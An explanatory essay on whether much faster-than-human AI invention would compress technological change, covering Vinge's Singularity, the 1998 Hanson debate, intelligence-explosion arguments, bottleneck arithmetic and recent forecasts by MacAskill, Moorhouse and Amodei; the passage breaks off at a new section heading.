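# Whether much faster-than-human invention would compress the timescale of technological change

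## What it means to compress the timescale of technological change

The timescale of technological change is the calendar time between the first conception of a technology and its wide use. Over the past two centuries, it has usually been decades. If machines could invent many times faster than people, that interval might shrink, though people disagree about how much. Compression is the factor by which it shrinks. If a technology takes four years instead of the forty it would once have taken, the compression is tenfold. A century of progress in a decade would be tenfold compression across all technologies.

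### The telephone as an example

In this discussion, an option is a candidate invention that somebody could pursue but that nobody has yet shown to work or to be wanted. The telephone was an option when Alexander Graham Bell patented it in 1876, and a molecule, a proof, a program or a plan can be one too. The invention rate is the number of new options that appear per calendar year. Selection is deciding which options get money, tests and further work. For example, an investor in 1876 with money for one electrical venture had to choose between the telephone, a better telegraph and whatever else inventors were offering. Once investors had chosen the telephone, people still had to run trials, manufacture it, string wires and slowly find subscribers.

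Economists have measured the last stretch best. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, estimates the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given country or industry. In its data, which cover 31 technologies and 139 countries, the mean lag is 41 years. For the telephone the mean is 51 years, but a tenth of the countries had it within about a year and another tenth waited 92 years or more. For the cellphone, which the paper dates to 1973, the mean is 14 years. For 4G mobile networks it is 2 years, though the 4G data count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it.

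These averages cover only the 57% of country-technology pairs for which Fink and colleagues' model gave plausible and precise estimates. They also depend heavily on the starting date. Fink and colleagues count the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype and get a lag of 37 years, but electric cars were on the road before 1900. The adoption lag also covers only part of the time a technology takes to reach wide use, because it can arrive in a country long before most people there have it. On average, developing economies use a technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, and for the telephone the estimate is roughly 28%.

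### Three meanings of "faster invention"

Invention could speed up because each mind works faster, more minds work at once, or the minds consider better options. People often treat these three changes as the same, but they have quite different effects on how long technological change takes.

Serial speed is how fast a single mind completes a chain of dependent steps. A faster mind finishes a long derivation sooner, but extra minds help very little because each line depends on the one before. Extra minds do raise the invention rate, since a thousand chemists can design a thousand molecules in the time one chemist needs for one, provided that no molecule depends on another.

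Better options save time in testing. Suppose a test lasts a year, a developer runs one test at a time, and one option in ten passes. The developer should expect ten years of testing per success. If one option in two passes, the expected wait falls to two years, even if nobody thinks any faster. A developer can also get part of this saving by paying to run more tests at once. With a one-in-ten pass rate, ten tests run side by side give about a 65% chance of a success in the first year.

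The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew part of this distinction in *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that started much of the debate. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster than its keepers, perhaps by a million times, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a better kind. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. A forecast that relies on strong superhumanity needs an argument that better minds are coming, not just faster ones.

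### The stage formula

Suppose a technology passes through several stages, one after another, with durations $d_1, d_2, \dots, d_n$, and that stage $i$ comes to run $s_i$ times faster. The new total is

$$T' = \frac{d_1}{s_1} + \frac{d_2}{s_2} + \dots + \frac{d_n}{s_n}$$

and the compression is the old total divided by $T'$. The example below is invented. It gives a technology 4 years of invention, 8 of testing, 3 of construction and approval, and 5 of adoption.

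| Case | Invention | Testing | Construction and approval | Adoption | Total years | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Invention 100 times faster | 0.04 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 16.04 | 1.25 |
| Invention and half of testing 100 times faster | 0.04 | 4.04 | 3 | 5 | 12.08 | 1.66 |
| Every stage 10 times faster | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |

In the second row, invention has dropped from four years to about fifteen days, but the technology still takes 16 years. Increasing the speed-up from a hundredfold to a millionfold could save at most those fifteen days. The other stages are now a bottleneck, meaning any stage or input that limits the speed of the whole because it does not speed up.

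The third row covers the case where half of what is called testing is really thought: designing trials, reading results and deciding what to try next. If that half speeds up along with invention, the total falls to about 12 years. This saves much more time than any further acceleration of invention could, so the amount of compression depends heavily on how much of the later stages is thinking. Even then, tenfold compression would require the remaining 12 years of physical testing, construction, approval and adoption to run about six times faster. The last row shows that a modest speed-up of every stage shortens the total more than a huge speed-up of one stage.

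Computer designers know the case of a single accelerated stage as Amdahl's law. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) gives the standard form: if a fraction $P$ of the work can spread over $N$ processors, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-P) + P/N}$$

The overall speedup never exceeds $1/(1-P)$, however large $N$ grows. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applied the same reasoning to computer chip design. If writing a candidate design takes a fifth of the total time and becomes 20 times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times faster. If writing took no time at all, the job would be 1.25 times faster. The invented technology above has the same limit because invention also takes a fifth of its time. Wang uses the one-fifth figure as an illustration, not as a claim about real chip projects.

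The formula does not show which stage is the slow one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) places the obstacle in thought, rather than in laboratory work, where one might expect it. It treats about 90% of scientific labour as routine execution that machines can speed up and the other 10% as insight that has to come one step at a time, which caps the overall gain at about tenfold. Two people can therefore accept the formula, and even agree on the ceiling, but disagree about what to speed up next.

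The formula describes one technology, but compressing a century into a decade involves a succession of them. Five technologies that take 20 years each, with each building on the last, fill a century. To fit them into a decade, each would have to take 2 years, as in the last row. Running more projects in parallel would increase the number of technologies that arrive in a given year, but a technology that takes 16 years would still not be in use within a decade.

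### What the formula leaves out

In practice, stages overlap, as when companies kept improving the telephone while selling it. Wang points out that elapsed time depends on the longest chain of tasks that have to wait for one another, so a team that checks designs while still producing them can finish sooner with the same total work. Overlap can also cancel a gain in speed, because producing a design sooner saves no time if it would have had to wait for the next scheduled review anyway.

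The durations also affect one another. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 options a year and a faster inventor sends it 5,000. The laboratory either falls further behind every month or turns away 99% of the options untested, in which case somebody has to decide which 1% to test. Wang's capacity condition is that work must arrive at the expensive checks more slowly than the checkers can complete it. Otherwise, adding candidates can reduce the number of finished designs. The formula leaves out this effect because it assumes a fixed length for each stage.

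Faster invention may also change how people test things. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will accelerate at different rates, depending on how far each can remove the delays in checking results. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, researchers can write a result in a formal language such as Lean and let a computer verify it, which has made checking far easier. In medicine, software that matches patients to clinical trials may shorten recruitment, one of the slower parts of a trial. These gains raise the speed-up of the testing stage, so a calculation that leaves it at 1 would underestimate compression.

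People may also choose different technologies. With many more options, developers can favour those that are quick to test or easy to build. Something similar happened with telephones. Fink and colleagues interpret their figures for mobile networks as evidence that developing countries bypassed fixed lines and went straight to mobile, which spared them running a wire to every house. A forecaster who correctly estimated how long the wiring would take would still have been wrong about when people could make calls.

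### The 1998 exchange

Vinge first presented his essay at a NASA symposium in 1993. He argued that minds that run through possibilities faster than ours would bring much faster progress, and that developments people had thought were "a million years" away would probably come within the next century. He called this change the Singularity.

Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, thought that conversations about the idea wandered too much to test it, so in August 1998 he announced that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words (Hanson, 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists all the invitees, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".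 Thirteen people commented and Vinge replied. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change.

In a post in *Singularity* on the second day of the open discussion, Hanson (1998) tried to define the disagreement. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might do almost anything given another billion years, but Vinge expected changes on that scale within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson asked for an analysis to support that schedule.

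Hanson did not really get one. Vinge had reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of further technical progress and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than past advances. Neither point includes a speed. Vinge did say he expected an extremely fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be safer. His main support was an analogy with how human foresight had outpaced natural selection. On 16 September Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and complained that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his views about timing.

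In the selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney expected new ideas to leave the laboratories far faster than society could take them up. Hanson answered that there had always been many more ideas than anyone could implement, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long been a limit. If he was right, faster invention adds to an existing backlog of unused ideas. Vinge made a similar point in 1993, when he wrote that progress without superhuman minds would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

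People have since taken three positions. Those who expect great compression think technological change is limited mainly by the speed of thought, so much faster thinkers would produce decades' worth of technology within years. Some doubters answer that speed would multiply the options without showing which are worth pursuing. Others hold that experiments, construction and adoption would not speed up just because ideas arrive faster.

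## The argument from the speed of thought

The argument that much faster thinking would bring much faster technological change goes back largely to one paragraph of Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, where he compared how natural selection, people and machines find out what works. Written as steps, the argument is as follows.

1. Natural selection tests a variation by producing an animal that has it and letting the animal live or die. The world "acts as its own simulator", and animals often adapt no faster than this process allows.
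2. People can imagine the result of an action before they take it. By running these "what-if's" in their heads, they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could.
3. Machines will run simulations of this kind much faster than brains do.
4. Simulation can stand in for trial in the world, so progress speeds up when simulation does.
5. Developments that people expected in "a million years", if ever, will therefore probably arrive within the next century.

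The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Vinge left unstated. Suppose somebody wants to cross a river on a fallen log. If she can tell by looking that the log will break, she doesn't have to try it. But if she is wrong about logs, imagining the crossing a million times a second won't keep her from falling in.

In the posts collected by Finney and colleagues, the programmer Hal Finney defended Vinge and offered the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of what machine simulation could do. He expected simulations to become larger, more detailed and more realistic as well as faster, and he suspected that simple ones would contribute little until they passed some threshold. But chess is unusually well suited to simulation. Its rules fix exactly what position follows from each move, so a simulated game is as good as a real one, whereas no known rules predict a new drug's effect on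 a patient with that precision.

Extra speed helps when scientists know the equations but lack the computing power to solve them, as with air flowing over a wing. When they don't know the equations, the simulation will be wrong however fast it runs, and the errors compound. If each step in a simulated chain of reasoning has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that ten steps in a row are all right is only about 35%. A fast thinker would therefore have to stop and check some of the steps against the real world.

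### What the comparison with natural selection supports

The comparison does show that running trials in the mind once produced an enormous speed-up. A forecaster extrapolating only from the pace of natural selection would not have predicted it. So a break with past trends is not enough reason to dismiss a second jump.

The comparison does not show how large a second jump would be. Vinge's "thousands of times" is the ratio between a process that takes generations and one that may take an afternoon. The next ratio would be between a brain and a machine and would depend on entirely different quantities. Taken literally, fitting a million years' developments into a century means compressing them by a factor of at least 10,000, but Vinge did not calculate that figure from anything.

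The second jump may also bring less than the first, because people already think through most of what they can predict reliably. The trials they still run are disproportionately the ones whose results they could not predict. Engineers can calculate whether a standard beam will hold a known load, but drug companies still have to test new drugs on patients. Machines that thought faster than people but knew no more would still have to run most of those trials. Machines with better models of the body could eliminate some of them, but that would be an improvement in the quality of thought rather than its speed.

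In his 1998 replies to commentators, Vinge called a near-vertical rise in progress a "plausible side effect" of superintelligence, reasoning mostly by analogy with past progress. The analogy can't support a much stronger claim than that. Hanson was not persuaded that the rise was even plausible, partly because progress had sped up over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed.

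### Machines that design machines

Vinge also expected fast minds to create still more capable ones, on a still shorter timescale, and quoted the British statistician I. J. Good on the "intelligence explosion". Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good expected the explosion because designing machines is one of those activities. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

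Good's argument is about the quality of thought, and it would hold even if the machine thought no faster than a person. Good expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain does, yet he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once. Making components a million times faster doesn't make a mind a million times faster, because a human brain has about 86 billion neurons working simultaneously. If one processor could stand in for a million neurons by dealing with each in turn, it would still take 86,000 processors to match a brain at normal speed.

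Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17 and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, put speed at the centre of the loop in 1996. Hanson (1996) quoted the argument in a reply on the Extropians list. Computer power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are themselves computers, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on:

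$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

In theory, computer power becomes infinite four years after computers match human researchers. Hanson immediately objected that computer power is not the same as smartness.

In the 1998 posts gathered by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky defended the calculation as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a forecast. He said that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that machines would have exactly human abilities. But he thought the calculation counted against people who accept vast changes over a billion years and reject them over a few years. He argued that they assume progress will continue at a human pace even when the researchers are no longer human.

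The loop also assumes that computer research involves no waiting. Suppose that three months of each original two-year doubling went on manufacturing chips, and that manufacturing never speeds up. The time for $n$ doublings is then

$$3.5\,(1 - 2^{-n}) + 0.25n \text{ years}$$

Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, would take about 6 years, compared with 4 without the three-month wait and 20 at the old human pace. The acceleration would still be large, but infinitely many doublings could no longer fit into a finite time, because each would take at least three months. In the long run, whether the real wait is three months or three weeks matters more than how fast the researchers think.

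In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion, in which each machine is more intelligent than the last, as in Good's argument, from a speed explosion, in which each is faster, as in Yudkowsky's. Either could happen without the other, but Chalmers noted that they would work especially well together, since faster designers would reach each more intelligent generation sooner. Evidence for a speed explosion need only show that machines keep getting faster at what people can already do, while evidence for an intelligence explosion must show that intelligence can keep improving itself.

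### Why more minds cannot replace a faster one

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, he wrote, such a system could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He treated collective superintelligence, made by joining many lesser minds, as a separate form that suits problems that can be divided into parts.

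To see how much the difference matters, let $W$ be the total work in a project, in years for one ordinary mind, and let $D$ be the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. With $N$ minds working at $s$ times human speed, the time $T$ satisfies

$$T \ge \max\left(\frac{W}{Ns}, \frac{D}{s}\right)$$

Suppose a project contains 500 person-years of work, including a chain of steps that must be done in order and would take 50 years at human speed. Ten people could finish it in 50 years at best. A thousand people would also need 50 years, because adding people doesn't shorten the chain. Ten minds running a hundred times faster could finish in six months.

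In one such chain from physics, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom built on the nucleus that Ernest Rutherford had proposed in 1911. Twice as many physicists in 1905 might have discovered the nucleus a little sooner, but half of them could not have worked on Bohr's problem in the meantime, because nobody yet knew it existed.

Extra minds can sometimes work on successive steps at once by guessing the results of earlier ones. If each step has ten plausible answers, one group can work on step one while ten others start on step two, each assuming a different answer to step one, and a hundred more start on step three. Then 111 groups finish three steps in the time of one. But the number of groups needed grows very quickly. Finishing seven steps in the time of one would take about 1.1 million groups, while a single mind running seven times faster would do it alone. Guessing also fails when nobody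 thought to list the right answer, which is common with important discoveries.

So serial speed can do something that numbers cannot do at any reasonable price. The simplest example is a 50-year chain of insights run at 100 times human speed, which takes half a year. But that figure assumes the original 50 years consisted entirely of thought. If part of the time went on waiting for results that arrive no sooner for a faster thinker, the saving shrinks:

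| Share of the 50 years spent waiting | Years of thought at 100 times speed | Years of waiting | Total years | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 5 | 5.45 | 9.2 |
| 25% | 0.375 | 12.5 | 12.875 | 3.9 |

Six months of waiting would halve the compression. If waiting makes up 10% of the original time, the chain of inventions fails to fit a century of technological change into a decade, and nearly all of the time it still takes is waiting.

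A six-month experiment would feel like 50 years to the fast thinker. It could use that time to work out what to do after every plausible result, much as the 111 groups did, or to design a single experiment that settles several steps at once. That might reduce the number of times it has to wait, but it would still have to wait for any result that it needs and can't predict.

### Fast minds of ordinary quality

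Max More, a philosopher who co-founded the Extropy Institute, accepted in his 1998 comment that machines would reach human level and that speeding them up would then be easy, but he doubted that this would change very much. He used Vinge's example of a fast dog and added that it still could not play chess or solve differential equations. A very fast human mind would likewise have an ordinary human imagination and struggle as humans do with long chains of reasoning. More expected millions of such minds working together to bring "impressively swift improvements", but not a radical break. He also pointed out that they would still have to wait for experiments and cooperate with slower people.

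A dog whose mind ran faster would still not play chess, because speed only brings forward what dogs already do. The example is weaker than it looks when applied to people, because what people do includes every invention of the past two centuries. If ordinary human minds would have invented something by 2125, faster minds of the same quality could in principle do the thinking for it much sooner. Quality limits which technologies a mind can ever reach, while speed affects how soon it reaches them, so ordinary quality might be enough to compress a century of technological change into a decade.

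More also argued that a community of people can match one fast machine by dividing up the research. That works for research that can be divided, but not when each step depends on the one before. His point about long chains of reasoning is harder to answer. If people lose their way after a certain number of steps, a faster mind would lose its way at the same step, only sooner.

Vinge had already granted some of this, writing that a mind that never grew in capacity would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person after a few thousand years. A mind running at a million times human speed would live through 3,000 years in about a day. Human science has avoided this problem partly because new people keep arriving with different ideas, and a community of fast minds would need some substitute. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list in September 1998, Vinge said that uploads, human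 minds copied into computers, would gain only weak superhumanity from running faster. They "would not become much greater within themselves", though they would look superhuman to outsiders.

Yudkowsky (1998) replied more directly in *Singularity Analysis*, calling More's objection the best anyone had raised. He argued that a human-level machine's thinking would not stay at ordinary quality for long, because the machine could combine human judgement with fast routine computation. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to Deep Blue. This player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, have a million moves checked in a fraction of a second, and then consider only the dozen most plausible futures. Speed at one level of thought does improve thinking at the level above in this example, but the example is from chess, where the fast checking is exact.

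Yudkowsky then asked whether such a machine could go on improving itself. In his account, greater intelligence lets the machine make its own program more efficient, and greater efficiency makes it more intelligent. The outcome depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. If every gain is $r$ times the last, the total is $1/(1-r)$ times the first gain when $r$ is below 1, and it has no limit when $r$ is 1 or more. For example, the total is twice the first gain at $r = 0.5$ and ten times the first gain at $r = 0.9$.

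Nobody in 1998 had measured $r$, and Yudkowsky repeatedly conceded that More could be right. He even suggested that, because people all have roughly the same level of intelligence, that level might be a barrier any mind would hit. He doubted this because people do not design their own brains and so have never really tried the loop. He guessed that a machine might stay at human level for ten years at most.

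### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge had less to say to More about quality. On the speed of the transition he simply referred back to the analogy with natural selection. He spent most of his reply on a possibility that More had dismissed, that machines would never reach human level at all. He asked readers to imagine writing an essay in 2050 on why it had been obvious all along that nothing would happen. The explanation he thought likeliest was what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", after the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Under the Counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of software, $E$, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, $H$:

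$$E = k \log H$$

Every tenfold improvement in hardware then adds the same amount to what software can do. Hardware that doubles every two years takes about 6.6 years to improve tenfold, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only straight-line growth in software. Vinge said he was not claiming this as a true principle, and admitted he had given no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

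The rule would greatly slow Yudkowsky's loop. Suppose machines match human researchers after 40 doublings of hardware, a number chosen only for illustration, and that their effectiveness as researchers grows in proportion to the number of doublings. The next doubling takes two years, as before. The doubling time would then fall to one year only after 40 more doublings, or about 56 years, whereas in Yudkowsky's version it does so after one doubling.

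Vinge imagined the Counterpoint appearing as a series of failed software projects, with systems "nibbled to death by rats" whenever designers tried to build something too complex. He took this possibility seriously, ranking failure to manage complexity second among the outcomes in the message that Hanson forwarded, after a very fast takeoff.

Vinge also said he would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers went on treating the creation of software as deterministic engineering. He would expect the Singularity if they began to get performance from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic, biological methods. He thought that within ten or fifteen years, animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of writing out line by line, so the second condition now largely holds. That makes hand-built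 complexity less likely to stop progress. Progress could still be logarithmic, however, since a trained system could also need ten times the hardware for each equal gain.

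## Estimates of a century's progress in a decade

Vinge never supplied the schedule that Hanson asked for in 1998. Several writers have done so since 2024, and they tend to estimate about a century of progress in a decade. This section begins with the most detailed estimate because its economic growth model can also be used to test Hanson's reasons for doubting that faster minds would bring lasting acceleration.

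### The idea production function

Economists who study long-run growth often treat technology as something that research effort produces. A common version of the model is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = d\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, the left side is its growth rate, $S$ is research effort and $d$ is a constant that sets the scale. Economists usually measure $A$ by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. By this measure, a "century of progress" means as much productivity growth as a century would normally bring, regardless of which inventions cause it.

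The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work. At $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, researchers working in parallel partly repeat one another's work, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ accounts for diminishing returns to research. At $\beta = 4$, the same effort produces a sixteenth as much growth once technology has doubled.

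If effort grows steadily, technology's growth rate settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that of effort. If, for example, effort has grown by 4% a year and technology by 1%, $\lambda/\beta$ must be a quarter, which fits both $\lambda = 1$ with $\beta = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ with $\beta = 2$. Past growth rates alone can't distinguish these two cases, which lead to quite different predictions about the future.

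Set today's technology and effort both to 1, so that $d$ is 0.01. Technology after $T$ years then satisfies

$$A_T^{\beta} = 1 + \beta d\int_0^{T} S^{\lambda}\,dt$$

A century of 1% growth multiplies technology by about 2.72. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, achieving that in a decade takes an average of 134 times today's research effort. The multiple is more than ten because the decade has to contain all the work of an ordinary century, during which researchers would have increased their effort every year, reaching about 55 times today's level by the end.

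With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, and with effort held constant through the decade, making a century's progress in that time takes about 1,020 times as many minds, or the present number running about 32 times faster. The two figures differ so much because a faster mind, unlike additional minds working in parallel, finishes one piece of work before choosing the next.

The figure of 32 depends on experiments speeding up too. A trial that now takes a year would have to finish in about eleven days.

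### From computing power to research effort

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) starts from the growth in the amount of thinking AI can do. The computing power used to train the largest AI models has grown about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Together, these raise effective training computation more than tenfold a year. The cost of running a model of fixed ability has also fallen about tenfold a year. A level of performance that cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in late 2022 cost about four cents less than three years later. The hardware available for running models has grown about 2.5 times a year. Multiplied by the tenfold gain in efficiency, this means the number of AI systems of a given ability that companies could run grows about 25-fold a year.

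The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that machine research effort is growing 25-fold a year, or 600 times faster. This comparison has limited value on its own, because 25 times a negligible amount may still be negligible. The growth starts to matter at what they call parity, when AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers do, and its effect would then increase very quickly. They imagine starting with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers and about ten million human ones. At 25-fold growth a year, the AI researchers would outnumber the humans within 18 months.

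They set out two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, training runs have stopped growing, other gains have slowed by about 30%, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, which multiplies it about ten million times over the decade. In the aggressive one, AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better at improving it, and effort multiplies about a hundred trillion times. They give roughly even odds that such a loop would accelerate.

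They then put these figures into the idea production function with $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\beta = 2.4$, which turns 4% growth in effort into 1.25% growth in technology. They estimate that effort must rise at least 600-fold to fit a century of progress into a decade, and that the conservative scenario would bring more than 300 years of progress.

The figure of 600 is based on effort jumping 21.5-fold at the start of the decade and then growing by 40% a year. If effort instead grows at a steady rate, solving the equation exactly shows that it must end the decade about 2,700 times higher, and the conservative scenario yields about 280 years of progress. The conclusion still holds, because the conservative scenario's ten million-fold increase is far above 2,700. Near the end of the argument, the paper mistakenly gives that increase as ten billion-fold, a thousand times the figure in its own table,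 but this error does not affect the conclusion.

The weaker part of the argument is the step before the equation, which treats a 25-fold increase in how many systems can run as a 25-fold increase in research effort. That holds only if the systems can do nearly all the thinking that research involves. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades, and Forethought's summary of the paper makes the bolder claim that the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out". The version on Forethought's website in August 2026 is more careful, warning that larger training runs may bring smaller and smaller improvements, and that a high score on hard science questions does not mean a model is close to replacing the scientists who answer them.

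### The allowance for physical work

Research also needs laboratories and people to work in them. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse split effort into thought, $C$, and physical inputs, $P$:

$$S = C^{0.7}P^{0.3}$$

The 0.7 comes from the share of research spending that goes on labour. If physical inputs don't grow at all, they estimate that thought has to increase about 10,000-fold, instead of about 1,000-fold, to produce a century of progress in a decade. The increase in their conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger than that. Under the revised equation, that scenario gives about 170 years of progress, down from 280.

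This formula is rather optimistic, because it assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. Getting ten times the effective research out of the same laboratories takes 27 times as much thinking, and each further tenfold increase takes 27 times as much again, without limit. They argue that it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the best experiments. Careful design probably can get much more out of each experiment, but it may not be able to do so indefinitely.

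In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic assumption, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. As the number of AI researchers grows, they first do the work that is easy to divide, which leaves mostly waiting for experiments that must be done in order. Growth then rises only with the logarithm of effort, as in Vinge's Murphy's Counterpoint. Under this assumption, multiplying effort by ten million raises growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%. That is above the 15% needed for tenfold progress, but MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case "no longer seems clear".

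Progress over the whole decade would be less than a growth rate of 19.6% suggests, because growth reaches that rate only at the end. If effort climbs steadily, growth averages about 10.6%, and the decade brings about 70 years of progress. This estimate also leaves out diminishing returns, which would lower the figure further.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on which curve is right at ten million times today's effort. The historical estimates behind $\lambda$ and $\beta$ come from a period in which effort rose only about twentyfold, and over that range a power law and a logarithm can look much alike.

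$\lambda$ could also be higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication arises because less able people join the profession as it grows, but copies of one AI system would not get worse as their number rose.

### Some things accelerate more than others

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, to speed up least. They argue that because overall progress is an average across fields, enough progress elsewhere could add up to a century's worth even if medicine made none.

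Suppose that a tenth of technology, measured by its contribution to productivity, advanced 100 times faster and the rest kept its old pace. The average would be nearly 11 times faster, but the timescale would not be compressed for the other nine-tenths. If drug development were in that group, new drugs would take as long as before. According to a footnote in the paper, such averages can also mislead because a sector that becomes very productive may shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did in the twentieth century.

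To show what uneven acceleration would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People in this story still think at normal speed, so for them it would be like living through the ordinary century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that leaders would make bad decisions, but people thinking at normal speed would also have to buy, license and learn to use the new technology.

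They allow for such lags but argue that a fixed lag of a few years would only delay the accelerated decade. That is correct for the rate at which technologies arrive, but each technology would still take at least as long as the lag to reach wide use.

### Amodei's compressed century of biology

Dario Amodei, who trained as a biologist and runs the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar figure for biology and medicine without using an equation. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in those fields into 5 to 10 years. Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes the passage.

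His prediction is about what he calls powerful AI, which he defined again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Two million copies at 50 times human speed would do the work of 100 million ordinary researchers, ten times the present world total. In the model with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, adding that work to today's effort and keeping the total constant for a decade would produce about 42 years of progress. The rest of the century's progress would have to come from concentrating on biology or from the quality of the thinking.

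Amodei's argument relies on the quality of researchers. The same few people make major discoveries repeatedly, which suggests to him that discovery takes skill and not just luck. He also thinks that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once. If so, hundreds of discoveries may already be possible for somebody clever enough to make them. But the repeated successes could also be explained by the money and good students that a scientist attracts after one big discovery, which would make a second more likely even if the first had been luck.

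Amodei thinks that intelligence helps a great deal, but that each increase helps less than the last and that the benefit varies by task. He calls this benefit the "marginal returns to intelligence". He rejects both the view that superhuman intelligence would transform the world at once and the view that it would add very little. He guesses that progress would speed up tenfold rather than a hundredfold, partly because it requires experiments and because some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

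Amodei is not firm about the upper end. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, in a passage that the engineer Glenn Lockwood quotes and agrees with. Both imply compression of at least a hundredfold, so he must be objecting to how soon it could start. An eight-month experiment takes up most of a single year, but over ten years researchers could run many such experiments in parallel and use the first results to build faster methods.

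In the 2024 essay, Amodei expected AI that builds better AI to have less effect than people imagine, because of diminishing returns. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, objected that he had given no reason for progress to slow down just above the level of the best humans. But in January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the loop of AI building better AI had already started and might be only a year or two from the point where AI builds its successor by itself.

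But he still expected diminishing returns. In a later interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a "Machine God" would do much better than 100 million geniuses at some problems in biology, because at some point "you just have to try things". The two positions are compatible, because AI could improve very fast while biology advanced more slowly.

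His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes an obstacle to the tenfold figure. He wrote that drugs typically take 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European approval process, and he expected AI to "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it. On the present schedule, a drug that entered the process at the start of his compressed century would reach patients around year eight. For the century to fit into five years, either regulators would have to move faster or the forecast would have to refer to discoveries instead of treatments.

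### Aschenbrenner's decade of AI software in a year

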